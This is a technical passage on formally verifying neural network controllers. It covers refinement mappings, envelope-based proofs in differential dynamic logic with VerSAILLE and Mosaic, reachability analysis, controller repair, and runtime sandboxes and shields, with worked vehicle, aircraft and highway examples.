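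*Internal continuity* means that if the upper level forbids a complete behaviour, this can be determined from the behaviour's visible part together with some finite piece of the behaviour. The property fails for a visible counter with a hidden flag that is set at the start and never changes. The flag is true in runs where the counter eventually stops and false where it counts forever. A run that counts forever with the flag true is forbidden, but its visible part is allowed, and each finite piece of it looks like the start of a run that will stop later.

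All three conditions are mild for safety. Abadi and Lamport prove that every safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism, and that every specification of a safety property is internally continuous. A network in a loop with a plant model is machine closed if it is described as a plain state machine, because that description has no supplementary property that could rule out any behavior. Abadi and Lamport conclude that refinement mappings can always prove the safety part if the specifications are properly written. In 1988 they did not know whether anything similar held for arbitrary liveness properties.

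Later authors removed most of the conditions. Hesselink uses an "eternity variable", whose value is set before the run starts and never changes. This makes the first two conditions unnecessary and weakens internal continuity to the requirement that the upper level may stop whenever the lower level may. Lamport and Merz need none of the three, only a sufficiently expressive language. They can also use a constant that differs from run to run, an idea Merz sums up as "many refinement mappings are better than one". Suppose a counter x eventually stops, and a hidden upper-level variable counts down the steps left. If n is the final value of x, the hidden variable can be mapped to n − x. No single n works for all runs, so each run uses the mapping given by its own n.

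### Matching choices instead of runs

Refinement as defined so far compares runs one at a time. Manolios's *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time* also compares the choices that remain open in each state. A lower-level state may be related to an upper-level state only if the two look the same and every infinite path from the lower-level state has a matching path from the upper-level one. Paths can match even if one stays longer than the other in states that look the same. One system refines another if some such relation links every lower-level state to its image under a map. In this framework, a map always exists when refinement holds, without the need for auxiliary variables or any of the three conditions.

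The maximum example shows why history becomes unnecessary. One mapping sends each lower-level state to the set containing only its maximum. When the maximum rises from 3 to 5, the images are {3} and {5}, and the upper level has no step between them. This is harmless in Manolios's framework, because the relation links "maximum 5" to *every* set whose largest element is 5, including {3, 5}, which the upper level reaches.

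However, this notion of refinement is stricter, so it holds in fewer cases. Once the upper-level sender has put 7 in z, it can only send 7, while the lower-level sender can still send anything. The lower level therefore does not refine the upper one in the branching sense, even though their visible behaviours are the same. Manolios recovers the ordinary notion by adding an oracle variable that records all choices in advance, so some form of prediction is still needed. For finite systems, checking the stricter notion takes time polynomial in the number of states, whereas checking inclusion of runs is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time.

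A mapping can also exist without showing that the implementation is correct. Manolios allows a map to reinterpret visible values, and illustrates the danger with one system that counts through the natural numbers and another that lists the primes. The map that sends i to the i-th prime "proves" that the counter implements the list of primes, although only the map computes primes. For a controller, someone therefore has to fix and justify the interface mapping before the existence of the rest of the mapping can show anything about the controller.

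### Four meanings of "no fixed mapping exists"

Someone who says that a network has no fixed mapping to its specification may mean only that nobody has written one down, which is normal for a trained network. The one-unit vehicle controller, v = −1.5 ReLU(p), came without a mapping, but it has an obvious one that sends each position to itself.

The claim may instead be that no function of the lower-level state works as a mapping, as with the maximum and the sender. This happens with a memoryless network whenever its specification records something about the past, such as that the last traffic light was red. Adding an auxiliary variable solves the problem.

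A mapping may also hold only approximately, or with some probability. If the systems themselves behave randomly, exact proofs are still possible, and Hasuo's *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations* treats probabilistic and nondeterministic systems in one theory. But a mapping that is right only most of the time, such as a learned state classifier, does not by itself show refinement, because Requirement 3 has to hold at every step of every run. If a mapping is right at 99.9% of steps and its errors are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of being error-free. Such a mapping can still support a statistical claim or suggest an exact mapping to prove.

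Finally, a mapping may exist for the current network and stop being valid when the weights change. For example, a mapping might read unit 12 of some layer and interpret a positive value as "braking". If units 12 and 13 are swapped along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function, but the mapping now reads the wrong unit. Retraining can cause this and much larger changes. In this case, no single mapping works for all versions of the network. Requiring one is a stronger demand than requiring a mapping for each version.

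In all four situations refinement may still be true. If it is false, the lower level has a visible behaviour that the upper level forbids. No mapping exists in that case, however many auxiliary variables are added, because a mapping would prove refinement and auxiliary variables don't change visible behaviour. For example, if the controller's weight is changed from −1.5 to −2.5 and the vehicle starts at p = 2, it drives at v = −5 and after half a second is at p = −0.5, inside the forbidden region. A single run like this shows that refinement is false, whereas a failed search for a mapping leaves open whether it is.

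### Why existence is not the main obstacle for safety

Take an upper level that expresses only safety and an interface mapping that everyone accepts. A visible event is anything that this interface exposes, such as an observation or an action. The argument then has five steps:

1. The upper level is deterministic over visible events. It has one starting state, each visible event leads from a given state to at most one next state, and nothing else changes its state.
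2. So the visible events up to now determine its current state.
3. A history variable can therefore keep track of that state. It starts in the upper level's starting state and follows the upper level's own rules at each event. It reads what goes into and comes out of the network, and never the weights or the activity of the units.
4. If refinement holds, the variable never gets stuck, because the upper level allows every sequence of events that the lower level can produce.
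5. The function that returns the value of this variable is then a refinement mapping.

Step 1 allows a driving specification to permit many accelerations if the chosen acceleration is a visible event. Determinism over visible events rules out only hidden choices, so the specification can permit a hundred accelerations and still have only one next state for each.

In the maximum example, whether the upper level's set can be determined depends on what is visible. If only the display is visible, an input of 4 after a 5 doesn't change it, so the set may or may not contain 4. Lamport and Merz use a variant in which the inputs are visible too, and the server reports whether each one is the highest so far, the lowest, both or neither. The visible past then determines the set, and the history variable only has to collect the inputs.

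A specification with hidden choices can be rewritten without them. Abadi and Lamport show that, for any visible safety property, a state machine can generate it by storing the visible sequence so far as its internal state. Such a machine has no hidden choices. The rewritten specification permits exactly the same visible behaviours, but it may be much larger and harder to read.

*Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) provides theorems that support the argument. Its automata take steps labeled with visible or hidden actions. A forward simulation from automaton A to automaton B is a relation between their states that meets two conditions. First, every starting state of A is related to some starting state of B. Second, if A steps from s′ to s and u′ is related to s′, then B can perform the same visible actions while moving from u′ to some state related to s. Unlike a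 refinement mapping, a forward simulation may relate one state of A to several states of B.

Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if B is deterministic and allows every finite sequence of visible actions that A can produce, then a forward simulation from A to B exists. It relates a state s of A to a state u of B whenever some visible sequence can lead A to s and B to u. This is the history variable of step 3, written as a relation. To get a function, they also require that exactly one execution lead to each state of A, and adding a history variable that records the whole past gives A that form. They also show that any forward simulation amounts to adding history and then applying a refinement mapping. So the argument holds, but it requires B to be deterministic. If B makes hidden choices, a forward simulation may not exist, and the proof may need a backward simulation, the counterpart of prophecy.

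### A policy with memory

A recurrent policy is a harder test, because it carries a memory from one run to the next and its actions depend on numbers that may be impossible to interpret. Suppose a vehicle that has seen a red light must stand still until it sees a green one. The upper level has two states, "free" at the start and "hold" after a red light.

In this constructed example, a policy's only memory is a number m. Seeing red sets m to 1 and seeing green sets it to 0. When a truck blocks the view, each update multiplies m by 0.9. After each update, the vehicle stands still if m is above 0.5 and drives otherwise.

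The history variable does not depend on m; it switches to "hold" at red and to "free" at green. After a red light and six blocked views, m is about 0.53 and the vehicle still waits. After the seventh, m is about 0.48 and the vehicle drives off while the history variable is still "hold". Refinement is therefore false, and the history variable locates the failure at the seventh blocked view.

Now change the rule for blocked views to 0.9m + 0.06. After a red light, m falls towards 0.6 and never goes below it, so the vehicle waits for as long as the view is blocked. (If the view stays blocked for long enough after a green light, the vehicle also stops for no reason, which a safety requirement permits.) The proof uses the invariant

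if the history variable is "hold", then m > 0.5.

Red sets m to 1, so the invariant holds at that moment. A blocked view changes any m above 0.5 to a value above 0.51, and green ends the hold. The invariant therefore holds after every event and guarantees that the vehicle stands still when it must.

The two policies have the same candidate mapping, which returns the history variable and was available before anyone chose a rule for m. The invariant distinguishes the safe policy from the unsafe one, and it is a fact about the network's memory.

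### What existence does not provide

The main objection to the argument is that a theorem that a mapping exists provides neither an inductive invariant nor a proof that anyone could carry out. Lamport and Merz write that their own completeness result "does not tell us anything about how to use the method in practice". Its proof stores entire behaviours in auxiliary variables and then reasons about those behaviours, which refinement mappings were supposed to avoid. Step 4 of the argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that refinement holds in order to show that the history variable never gets stuck, but someone who wants to certify a controller has to prove that refinement holds.

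In ordinary software proofs too, having a mapping does not finish the proof. Lynch and Vaandrager observe that people who verify real examples almost always prove a collection of invariants first and then use them to match the steps. In an example by Lamport and Merz, a server outputs the average of its inputs. The mapping is correct, but one obligation fails in a state where the stored list of inputs contains something that is not a number. The server can never reach that state, but they have to prove an invariant that excludes it before the obligation holds.

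The missing invariant can be very hard to find for a network. For the toy policy, it was a bound on one number. A memory of 100 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values, so an algorithm that has to list the states is useless even if it takes time polynomial in the number of states.

The objection is correct about the effort required, but it doesn't refute the argument that a mapping exists. Abadi and Lamport left open which languages can express the auxiliary variables that their theorem requires. A deterministic specification avoids this problem because the history variable uses the specification's own rules. If the variable also has an extra value, "violated", for events that the specification forbids, it is defined whether or not refinement holds, and the safety question becomes whether the system can ever reach "violated". Changing the weights doesn't change the variable, but it may change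 the proof that "violated" is unreachable. For a recurrent policy, that proof needs an invariant over the plant, the history variable and the network's memory. The proof is easier for a policy without memory, because the invariant only has to describe the plant and the history variable, and the network matters only through the action it picks in each situation.

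## Checking the network against a set of permitted actions

A policy without memory affects safety only through its actions, so the safety proof can have two parts. The first shows that a certain set of actions keeps the plant safe, and the second shows that the network always picks from that set. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced a method of this kind, VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. It treats the whole network as one component.

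### Proving the envelope safe

The set of safe actions takes the form of a control envelope, a nondeterministic controller that permits every action proved safe in each state. For the vehicle on a line, Prebet and colleagues write the envelope as a two-command program in differential dynamic logic:

v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0).

The first command gives the velocity v an arbitrary value. The second discards the run unless the condition in brackets holds. The plant is a program too. It sets a clock t to 0 and lets the position follow p′ = v for as long as t ≤ T. The safety claim is then

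T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(envelope; plant)\*] p > 0,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

The proof uses the inductive invariant p > 0. Suppose p is positive and the envelope permits v. After t seconds the vehicle is at p + tv. If v is zero or more, this position is at least p. If v is negative, the position is at least p + Tv, because t ≤ T, and the envelope's condition makes p + Tv positive. So the vehicle's position stays positive throughout every permitted step. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check this argument, which covers trips of any length and does not involve a network.

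### From the envelope to a condition on the network

A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a controller monitor, a formula that compares the state before and after the controller acts. With x⁺ for the new value of x, the vehicle's monitor is

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0.

The monitor is a formula that is true when the controller leaves the vehicle's position unchanged, chooses a permitted velocity and resets the clock. ModelPlex derives this formula with the proof rules of differential dynamic logic, which guarantee that the envelope of permitted actions could have made any change that satisfies the formula.

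What remains is to prove that the network's output satisfies the monitor in every state of the invariant. The first and last conditions hold by construction, which leaves

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0,

where v⁺ is the network's output at p. Take the network v = −1.5 ReLU(p) with T = 0.5. For positive p the output is −1.5p, so p + Tv⁺ = p − 0.75p = 0.25p, which is positive. The check passes, and the vehicle is safe from every positive starting position, however irregularly the controller runs within its limit of T. With a weight of −3 instead, p + Tv⁺ = p − 1.5p = −0.5p, and the check fails for every positive p. A weight of −k passes exactly when k < 2. At k = 2 the vehicle could reach position 0, which the requirement forbids.

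The check must cover only states that satisfy the invariant. At p = −1, the network outputs 0 and p + Tv⁺ = −1, which violates the monitor, but a vehicle that starts at a positive position never reaches p = −1.

A safe network can fail the check. For this vehicle, a failure does mean that the network is dangerous, because the envelope forbids only velocities that could bring the vehicle to 0 or beyond before the next run. But a cautious engineer might double the margin and require p + 2Tv > 0. The network with weight −1.5 would then fail, although it is safe, because p − 1.5p = −0.5p is negative. A network can also fail because the envelope forbids its action in a state that it never reaches in practice.

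### The mirror program

Refinement in differential dynamic logic relates two programs, and a network is not a program of that logic. Teuber and colleagues therefore construct one that behaves exactly like it, the nondeterministic mirror. They start from a formula κ that is true exactly when the output variables hold the network's outputs for the given inputs. For the one-unit network, κ is

(p > 0 ∧ v⁺ = −1.5p) ∨ (p ≤ 0 ∧ v⁺ = 0),

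and the mirror is

v⁺ := \*; ?κ; v := v⁺.

This program guesses a velocity, discards the run if the guess differs from the network's output, and otherwise adopts it. It would be impractical for controlling a car, but it is used only in the proof. For a larger network, κ also contains an existentially quantified variable for the value of each internal unit, but nobody has to specify what any unit is for.

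The safety theorem then follows by induction on the number of controller runs. Suppose the system's behavior so far is one the envelope system allows, and its current state satisfies the invariant. The mirror's next action satisfies κ, so by the network check it also satisfies the monitor, which means the envelope allows it. Because the plant is the same in both systems, the envelope system still allows the resulting behavior, and the invariant still holds. The envelope system is safe, so the system with the network is too. This is a refinement proof whose mapping is the identity on position, velocity and clock.

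The theorem requires κ to allow at least one output for every input. Otherwise one could set κ to FALSE and pass every check, because a program without runs has no unsafe runs. A trained network meets the requirement automatically.

The method also lets engineers limit the variables to the ranges on which they trained the network, by adding a test to the plant that discards any run outside them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a vehicle that leaves those ranges.

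### What becomes of the ten obligations

We can see what this route saves by applying Kolano and colleagues' ten obligations for parallel components. Suppose the upper level has one transition, "decide", whose entry assertion is the invariant and whose exit assertion is the monitor. The lower level also has one transition, which evaluates the whole network.

| Group | For a single opaque network |
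|---|---|
| Durations | Still meaningful, but about the processor and not the weights. They hold automatically if the duration of "decide" is the network's computation time. |
| Entry | The state is in the invariant whenever the network starts. This follows from the induction above. |
| Exit | The network's output satisfies the monitor. |
| Calls | Trivial, since one call above is one call below. |
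| Exclusion | Trivial, since a component executes one transition at a time. |
| Firing | Replaced by the assumption that the controller runs at least every T seconds. |
| Unchanged variables | Holds for v, which only the controller sets. Loses its meaning for p, which the plant changes continuously. |
| Initial state | The starting states lie in the invariant. A network without memory has no starting state of its own. |
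| Local axioms | Facts about constants, such as T > 0, which do not involve the network. |

Nearly all the difficulty is now in the exit obligation. It is one formula about the entire network, and only a computer can prove it for a network of useful size.

The circuit's proof that its two multipliers always start together has no counterpart for the network, because there is nothing to synchronize. The unproved condition that both multipliers take their inputs from the same call has no direct counterpart either. A weaker form of that condition remains in the model, because the program reads all of the network's inputs in a single state. The model would not fit a car that combined a new speed reading with an old distance reading. It also would not fit a controller whose actions arrive late, a timing problem that needs separate treatment.

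### Solving the network query

To prove the exit obligation, a tool searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the invariant but produces an output that violates the monitor. If none exists, the obligation holds. For the one-unit network the query is linear, and Prebet and colleagues note that most modern network verifiers could answer it.

Realistic envelopes are harder. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a cruise-control envelope contains conditions such as

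p_rel − v_rel² / (2B) ≥ 0,

where p_rel is the gap to the car ahead, v_rel the closing speed and B the maximum braking deceleration. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, and only in a fixed logical format. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, a procedure that breaks a polynomial query into pieces that these verifiers can handle.

Mosaic first adds linear approximations of each curved condition. For example, if speeds range from 0 to 100 and B = 5, the exact condition requires a gap of at least v_rel²/10. A crude linear version requires a gap of 1,000 at speeds above 50 and 250 at all others. Every state that meets the crude condition also meets the exact one. Mosaic then divides the input space into non-overlapping regions, each with a single query in the standard format, and passes the queries to an ordinary verifier.

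The approximation can cause false alarms. A gap of 500 at a speed of 60 violates the crude condition but meets the exact one, which requires only 360. Mosaic removes these false alarms by checking the exact conditions near each counterexample. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so in some region around any counterexample the whole network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. A solver for polynomial arithmetic can check the exact conditions on that function, and the computation required does not depend on the size of the network. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete for piecewise linear networks, meaning that it reports a network as unsafe if and only if a real counterexample to the query exists within the given ranges.

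The order in which Mosaic splits the query matters a lot in practice. For the aircraft networks below, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000. In the worst case, Mosaic's running time still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. Encoding the whole network for a polynomial solver would make the running time doubly exponential in the number of ReLUs too.

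If the network consists of polynomial pieces, as every ReLU network does, and the invariant and monitor are also polynomial, the query is a formula of real arithmetic, so an algorithm can always settle it. This decidability result does not cover networks with sigmoid or tanh units, although VerSAILLE's safety theorem does. The implementation, NCubeV, handles only ReLU networks.

### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

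The main test of the method used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons each, 270 in total, and chooses among nine advisories. The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved that an envelope for this problem is safe, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse the envelope and its invariant.

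They analyzed encounters with an intruder in level flight, for relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second and 6 to 40 seconds until the potential collision. The network's behaviour depends on the previous advisory, so each one required its own proof:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
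| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

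Listing every counterexample region took most of the time in the unsafe cases. The first counterexample appeared after 2 to 83 minutes. In one counterexample, the network's advice to the pilot switches from a climb to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The envelope permitted an alternative that would have avoided the near collision.

The two "safe" results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", as Jeannin's work did, and apply only to intruders in level flight. A partial search of other encounters found counterexamples for these two cases as well.

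Another experiment shows why testing could not replace the proof. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. The network performed very well in simulation, but the verifier found that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

### Closed-loop reachability

Other tools need no envelope. They start from a set of possible initial states and compute a set that contains every state the system can reach after one run of the controller, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many runs as the computation covered.

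The time limit disappears only if one set lies entirely inside an earlier one. Suppose the vehicle with weight −1.5 starts between 1 and 2, and its controller always runs at the last permitted moment. The sets are then [1, 2], [0.25, 0.5], [0.0625, 0.125] and so on. None contains a forbidden position, but none lies inside an earlier one, so the computation never finishes. If the starting set is instead all positions above 0 and up to 2, the next set is all positions above 0 and up to 0.5. It lies inside the first, so the proof is complete after one step. But a tool that stores sets as boxes with their edges included would have to add position 0, which is unsafe. Teuber and colleagues report that, more generally, approximation errors kept existing closed-loop tools from proving safety for unlimited time on the whole region where a safe action exists.

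An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, shows what such tools attempt. In its report on neural network controllers, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. Three of them are typical:

| Benchmark | Variables describing the plant | Controller | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s |
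| Cart stabilized by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers | 5 or 20 s |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s |

The starting sets are small as well. The steered car starts somewhere in a square with sides of 0.05, and the tools have to show that it reaches its destination within 10 seconds. This is a liveness requirement with a deadline, which a safety envelope could not express. A companion competition, VNN-COMP, covers properties of networks without a plant. VerSAILLE reduces its safety question to such a property, though usually a nonlinear one.

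One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of holding each action until the network runs again. This assumption can change whether a controller is found safe. If the vehicle with weight −3 reacted continuously, it would follow p′ = −3p, and its position would shrink towards 0 without reaching it. The controller is unsafe only because it holds each velocity for up to half a second.

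Engineers can also train a network so that reachability analysis will succeed. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute the reachable sets during training and penalize the network if the sets are large, overlap obstacles or keep moving near the goal. For a simple vehicle model, the set after 23 steps lay inside the set after 22, so the vehicle stays within the step-22 set from then on. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they showed that a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons avoids two obstacles over 20 steps.

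### How far the tools scale

The size of network that can be checked depends heavily on the property. Tools that prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't change the output, sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they examine only a tiny part of the input space, while an envelope check has to cover the whole invariant. In 2024, the 270 ReLUs of the aircraft networks were near the limit for such global properties. Teuber and colleagues knew of no other global analysis beyond about 100 ReLUs, and of no similar work on unlimited-time safety beyond 30 neurons.

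The number of variables is a separate limit. The aircraft networks have only three inputs, and the plants in the table above have at most six variables. Adding neurons to a controller with three inputs is a much smaller change than replacing those inputs with an image. Later methods stay within the same range of dimensions. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, name higher-dimensional systems as their most important remaining challenge.

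### Repairing a controller that fails

When a network fails the check, an engineer can leave it unchanged and check its actions against the monitor while the vehicle drives. Prebet and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A runtime monitor tests each action and substitutes a fallback if the test fails. A shield chooses the action that the network rates highest among those that pass. Both require a computer to evaluate the formula at every run, and the runtime monitor also requires a fallback that is always safe.

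Kresse and colleagues change the controller instead. Blocking the last action before a crash isn't enough, because the car may have needed to brake many steps earlier. Retraining can fix one failure but cause others. Their procedure, ReachECO, runs closed-loop reachability analysis until it finds a possible failure, then looks for a different action at that point. If no action there leads to safety, it goes back one step and searches again. It then looks for a single controller that meets the requirements collected from all the failures, with few changes from the original.

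The method works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. Kresse and colleagues use a type that they can train like a neural network and write exactly as a digital circuit, so each repair is a small addition to the circuit. They prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated time and that the procedure always ends, though it may end without an answer. With an exhaustive search, it finds a repair whenever its approximation of the plant allows one.

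ReachECO repaired all five trained cruise-control controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It needed about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's actions when given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. Repeatedly checking ReLU controllers with NCubeV and retraining them on the failures also produced proofs, but took about 1,760 seconds and changed about 48% of the actions. The two methods repaired different types of network, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the repair methods alone. A third method added small patches to a ReLU network and changed only 1.2% of its actions, but NCubeV could not verify the patched network because of its unusual structure.

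In a driving task, a controller caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated trips, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the analysis was too pessimistic.

### Is the envelope the missing mapping?

One could object that VerSAILLE still needs a decomposition, because someone has to write the envelope, which might seem to be the mapping that a trained network lacks.

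The envelope fixes part of a mapping, since it determines which variables the network reads and sets. The proof about it also supplies the inductive invariant, which can be the hardest part to find. But the envelope contains nothing about layers or units and assigns no task to any part of the network. The same envelope therefore works for a network with one ReLU, a network with 270, or a hand-written program with no neurons. If an engineer retrains the network, the envelope and its proof remain valid, and only the network query has to run again. A mapping that read "braking" from unit 12 would lack these advantages. The method requires an understanding of the plant but no decomposition of the controller.

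The objection is stronger as a point about labour. Experiments with ReachECO on a smaller cruise-control problem suggest how much time such understanding saves. Verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without any knowledge of which states lead to an unavoidable crash, 29 seconds when the procedure learned about these states as it ran, and 3 seconds with the exact set. That set is the counterpart of an invariant, because the car can always brake in time from any state outside it.

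The people who can supply an envelope are usually control engineers who know the plant. Teuber and colleagues mention three ways to get one: proving it in KeYmaera X, taking it from earlier work (as they did for aircraft), or generating it with the synthesis tool CESAR. Cars on a straight road and aircraft on simple paths appear often in this literature because their physics is well understood. For a robot hand or a vehicle on loose gravel, no known envelope may be both safe and permissive enough for a useful network to pass.

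In that case, one can try to learn the invariant too. A control barrier function is a function B of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or more, some available action must limit how fast B falls and keep it from dropping below zero. The system can then always stay inside the set of states where B ≥ 0. Researchers often train a neural network to serve as B, and then have to prove that it meets the definition.

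Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this by enclosing the network and its rate of change between linear bounds. If the bounds are too loose to decide a region, they split the region and try again. Their method took 1.7 seconds on a problem that took the solver dReal 635 seconds. In 145 seconds, it verified a function with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out. Their hardest case took 36 minutes and about three million regions. These networks are barrier functions, not controllers, so their sizes are not directly comparable to the 270 ReLUs above.

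A verified barrier function B supplies an invariant, and one can then check a policy against the actions that keep B from falling too fast. But the definition, like the analysis in immrax, assumes that the controller can react at every instant. A controller that holds each action for half a second needs an additional margin and a proof that the margin is large enough.

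## Permitted actions tested on a highway controller

Run-time monitors and shields can keep a car safe without any analysis of its network's weights, even if the network fails the envelope check. Prebet and colleagues tried both on a simulated highway car and also checked two networks offline, so their study can be used to compare run-time enforcement, verification and ordinary testing on one task.

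### Enforcing the envelope at run time

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a pipeline that turns a proved envelope into an executable "sandbox" around an untrusted controller. The sandbox first checks that the starting state meets the assumptions of the safety proof. It then repeats four steps:

1. Get an action from the untrusted controller.
2. Evaluate the controller monitor on that action, and replace the action with a fallback if the monitor is false.
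3. Carry out the resulting action.
4. Read the sensors and check that the plant moved in a way the model allows.

The sandboxed system refines the envelope system whatever the network outputs, even random numbers. Suppose the current state satisfies the invariant. If the network's action passes the monitor, the envelope permits it. If the action fails, the sandbox uses the fallback, which has already been proved to pass the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. In both cases the envelope could have taken the same step, so the envelope's own proof shows that the invariant still holds at the next run.

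For the vehicle on a line, the monitor requires p + Tv > 0. Standing still can be the fallback because p + T·0 is positive whenever p is. With T = 0.5, the unsafe network with weight −3 outputs v = −6 at p = 2. This would take the vehicle to −1, so the sandbox sets v to 0 instead.

A shield makes better use of a network that rates several actions, because it can pick the highest-rated action that is permitted. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call their version Justified Speculative Control. If a network at p = 2 rates −6 highest, then −3, then 0, the shield rejects −6 and picks −3, which keeps the vehicle at 0.5 or more until the next run. The refinement argument is the same, as long as at least one action is always permitted. A shield can also operate during training, so the learner explores without crashing.

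### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor relies on correct measurements. Suppose the vehicle is at p = 2 but its sensor reads 2.2. A velocity of −4.2 passes the monitor, since 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1, but it can take the vehicle to −0.1. Bohrer and colleagues' theorem therefore assumes that the true values lie within the intervals the sandbox uses in its computations. The sandbox rounds conservatively and uses the fallback if it can't determine whether the monitor is true. This covers rounding in the computation, but their implementation treats the sensor readings as exact.

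In every state of the invariant, the envelope must permit at least one action that the vehicle can carry out, so that a fallback is always available. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show how easily an envelope with a valid safety proof can fail this requirement once small errors enter. They treat control as a game in which one player picks an action and an opponent then disturbs it by at most δ. An envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe.

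Standing still fails this test for the vehicle on a line. If the actual velocity can be off by δ, a vehicle told to stop may creep towards 0 at speed δ and eventually reach it. A fallback of v = δ, which backs away slowly, fixes this because the actual velocity is then never negative. An existing cruise-control envelope that VerSAILLE had used had the same problem. Its proof relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate, so any shortfall could cause a crash, and the envelope had to be revised and proved again.

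The sandbox's guarantee assumes that the plant behaves as modeled. Step 4 detects some departures from the model, but only after they happen. A car on ice, for example, may have lost too much distance to avoid a collision by the time the check fails. Bohrer and colleagues guarantee nothing after the check fails, and their program then runs whatever emergency code the user has supplied.

Fulton and Platzer tested a shielded cruise controller in a simulator that departed from the model by moving the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%. After 100,000 training steps, the shielded controller crashed from 5 of the 12,848 starting states, while an unshielded one crashed from 10,561. So the shield still helped when its theorem no longer applied, at least for that disturbance.

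The network must also be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory, a condition on the software that Bohrer and colleagues assume but do not prove.

### Safety without progress

The vehicle stopped at p = 2 will stay there forever. Its position does not change, so on every later run the network outputs −6 and the sandbox rejects it. The safety theorem does not rule this out.

The cruise-control experiment shows the same weakness on a larger scale. In the version without disturbances, Fulton and Platzer ran each learned controller from every starting state in which a safe policy existed and sorted the outcomes:

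| After 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Lost track of the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without shield | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The shield eliminated the crashes and made steady following more common, but in 96% of cases the shielded car braked so much that it lost the car it was supposed to follow. The envelope permits this because a car that keeps falling back avoids collisions, so good driving still has to come from training.

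### The highway model

The highway task comes from a challenge posed for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. A network drives one car, the ego car, and must not hit nearby cars. Prebet and colleagues model a single lane with the ego car and one other car. Each car has length L and a speed between 0 and V. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within physical limits. The ego car's controller runs at irregular intervals, at least once every T seconds.

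The ego car's brakes also vary. It can always decelerate at a rate of at least B_min, but it can't count on more, whereas the car ahead may brake at up to B_max. Write x and v for position and speed, with the subscript e for the ego car and o for the other. When the ego car is behind, the central condition is

x_e + v_e²/(2B_min) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B_max).

It requires enough room for both cars to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible and the ego car only as hard as it can be sure of. If the ego car holds some other acceleration a until the next run and doesn't stop before then, the left side needs an extra term for the distance and speed gained in the meantime:

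(a/B_min + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv_e).

Suppose, for example, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with B_min = 5, B_max = 10, T = 1 and L = 5 in matching units. The ego car needs 40 metres to stop and the other car needs 20, so braking is safe only if their positions are more than 25 metres apart. Coasting adds 20 metres, so it requires more than 45 metres. Accelerating at 5 adds another 25, so it requires more than 70. At a distance of 50 metres, the envelope therefore permits braking and coasting but forbids accelerating.

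If the ego car is ahead, it may have to speed up to avoid being hit from behind. Prebet and colleagues reuse their reasoning from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the speed limit V, who sees a car as stopped when it reaches that speed. Cars in one lane can't swap places, so the two cases have separate proofs.

### From three outputs to one acceleration

The envelope sets an acceleration, but the network outputs three scores, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The surrounding software carries out the action with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the lower speed. This mismatch is small, but an interface mapping has to resolve it.

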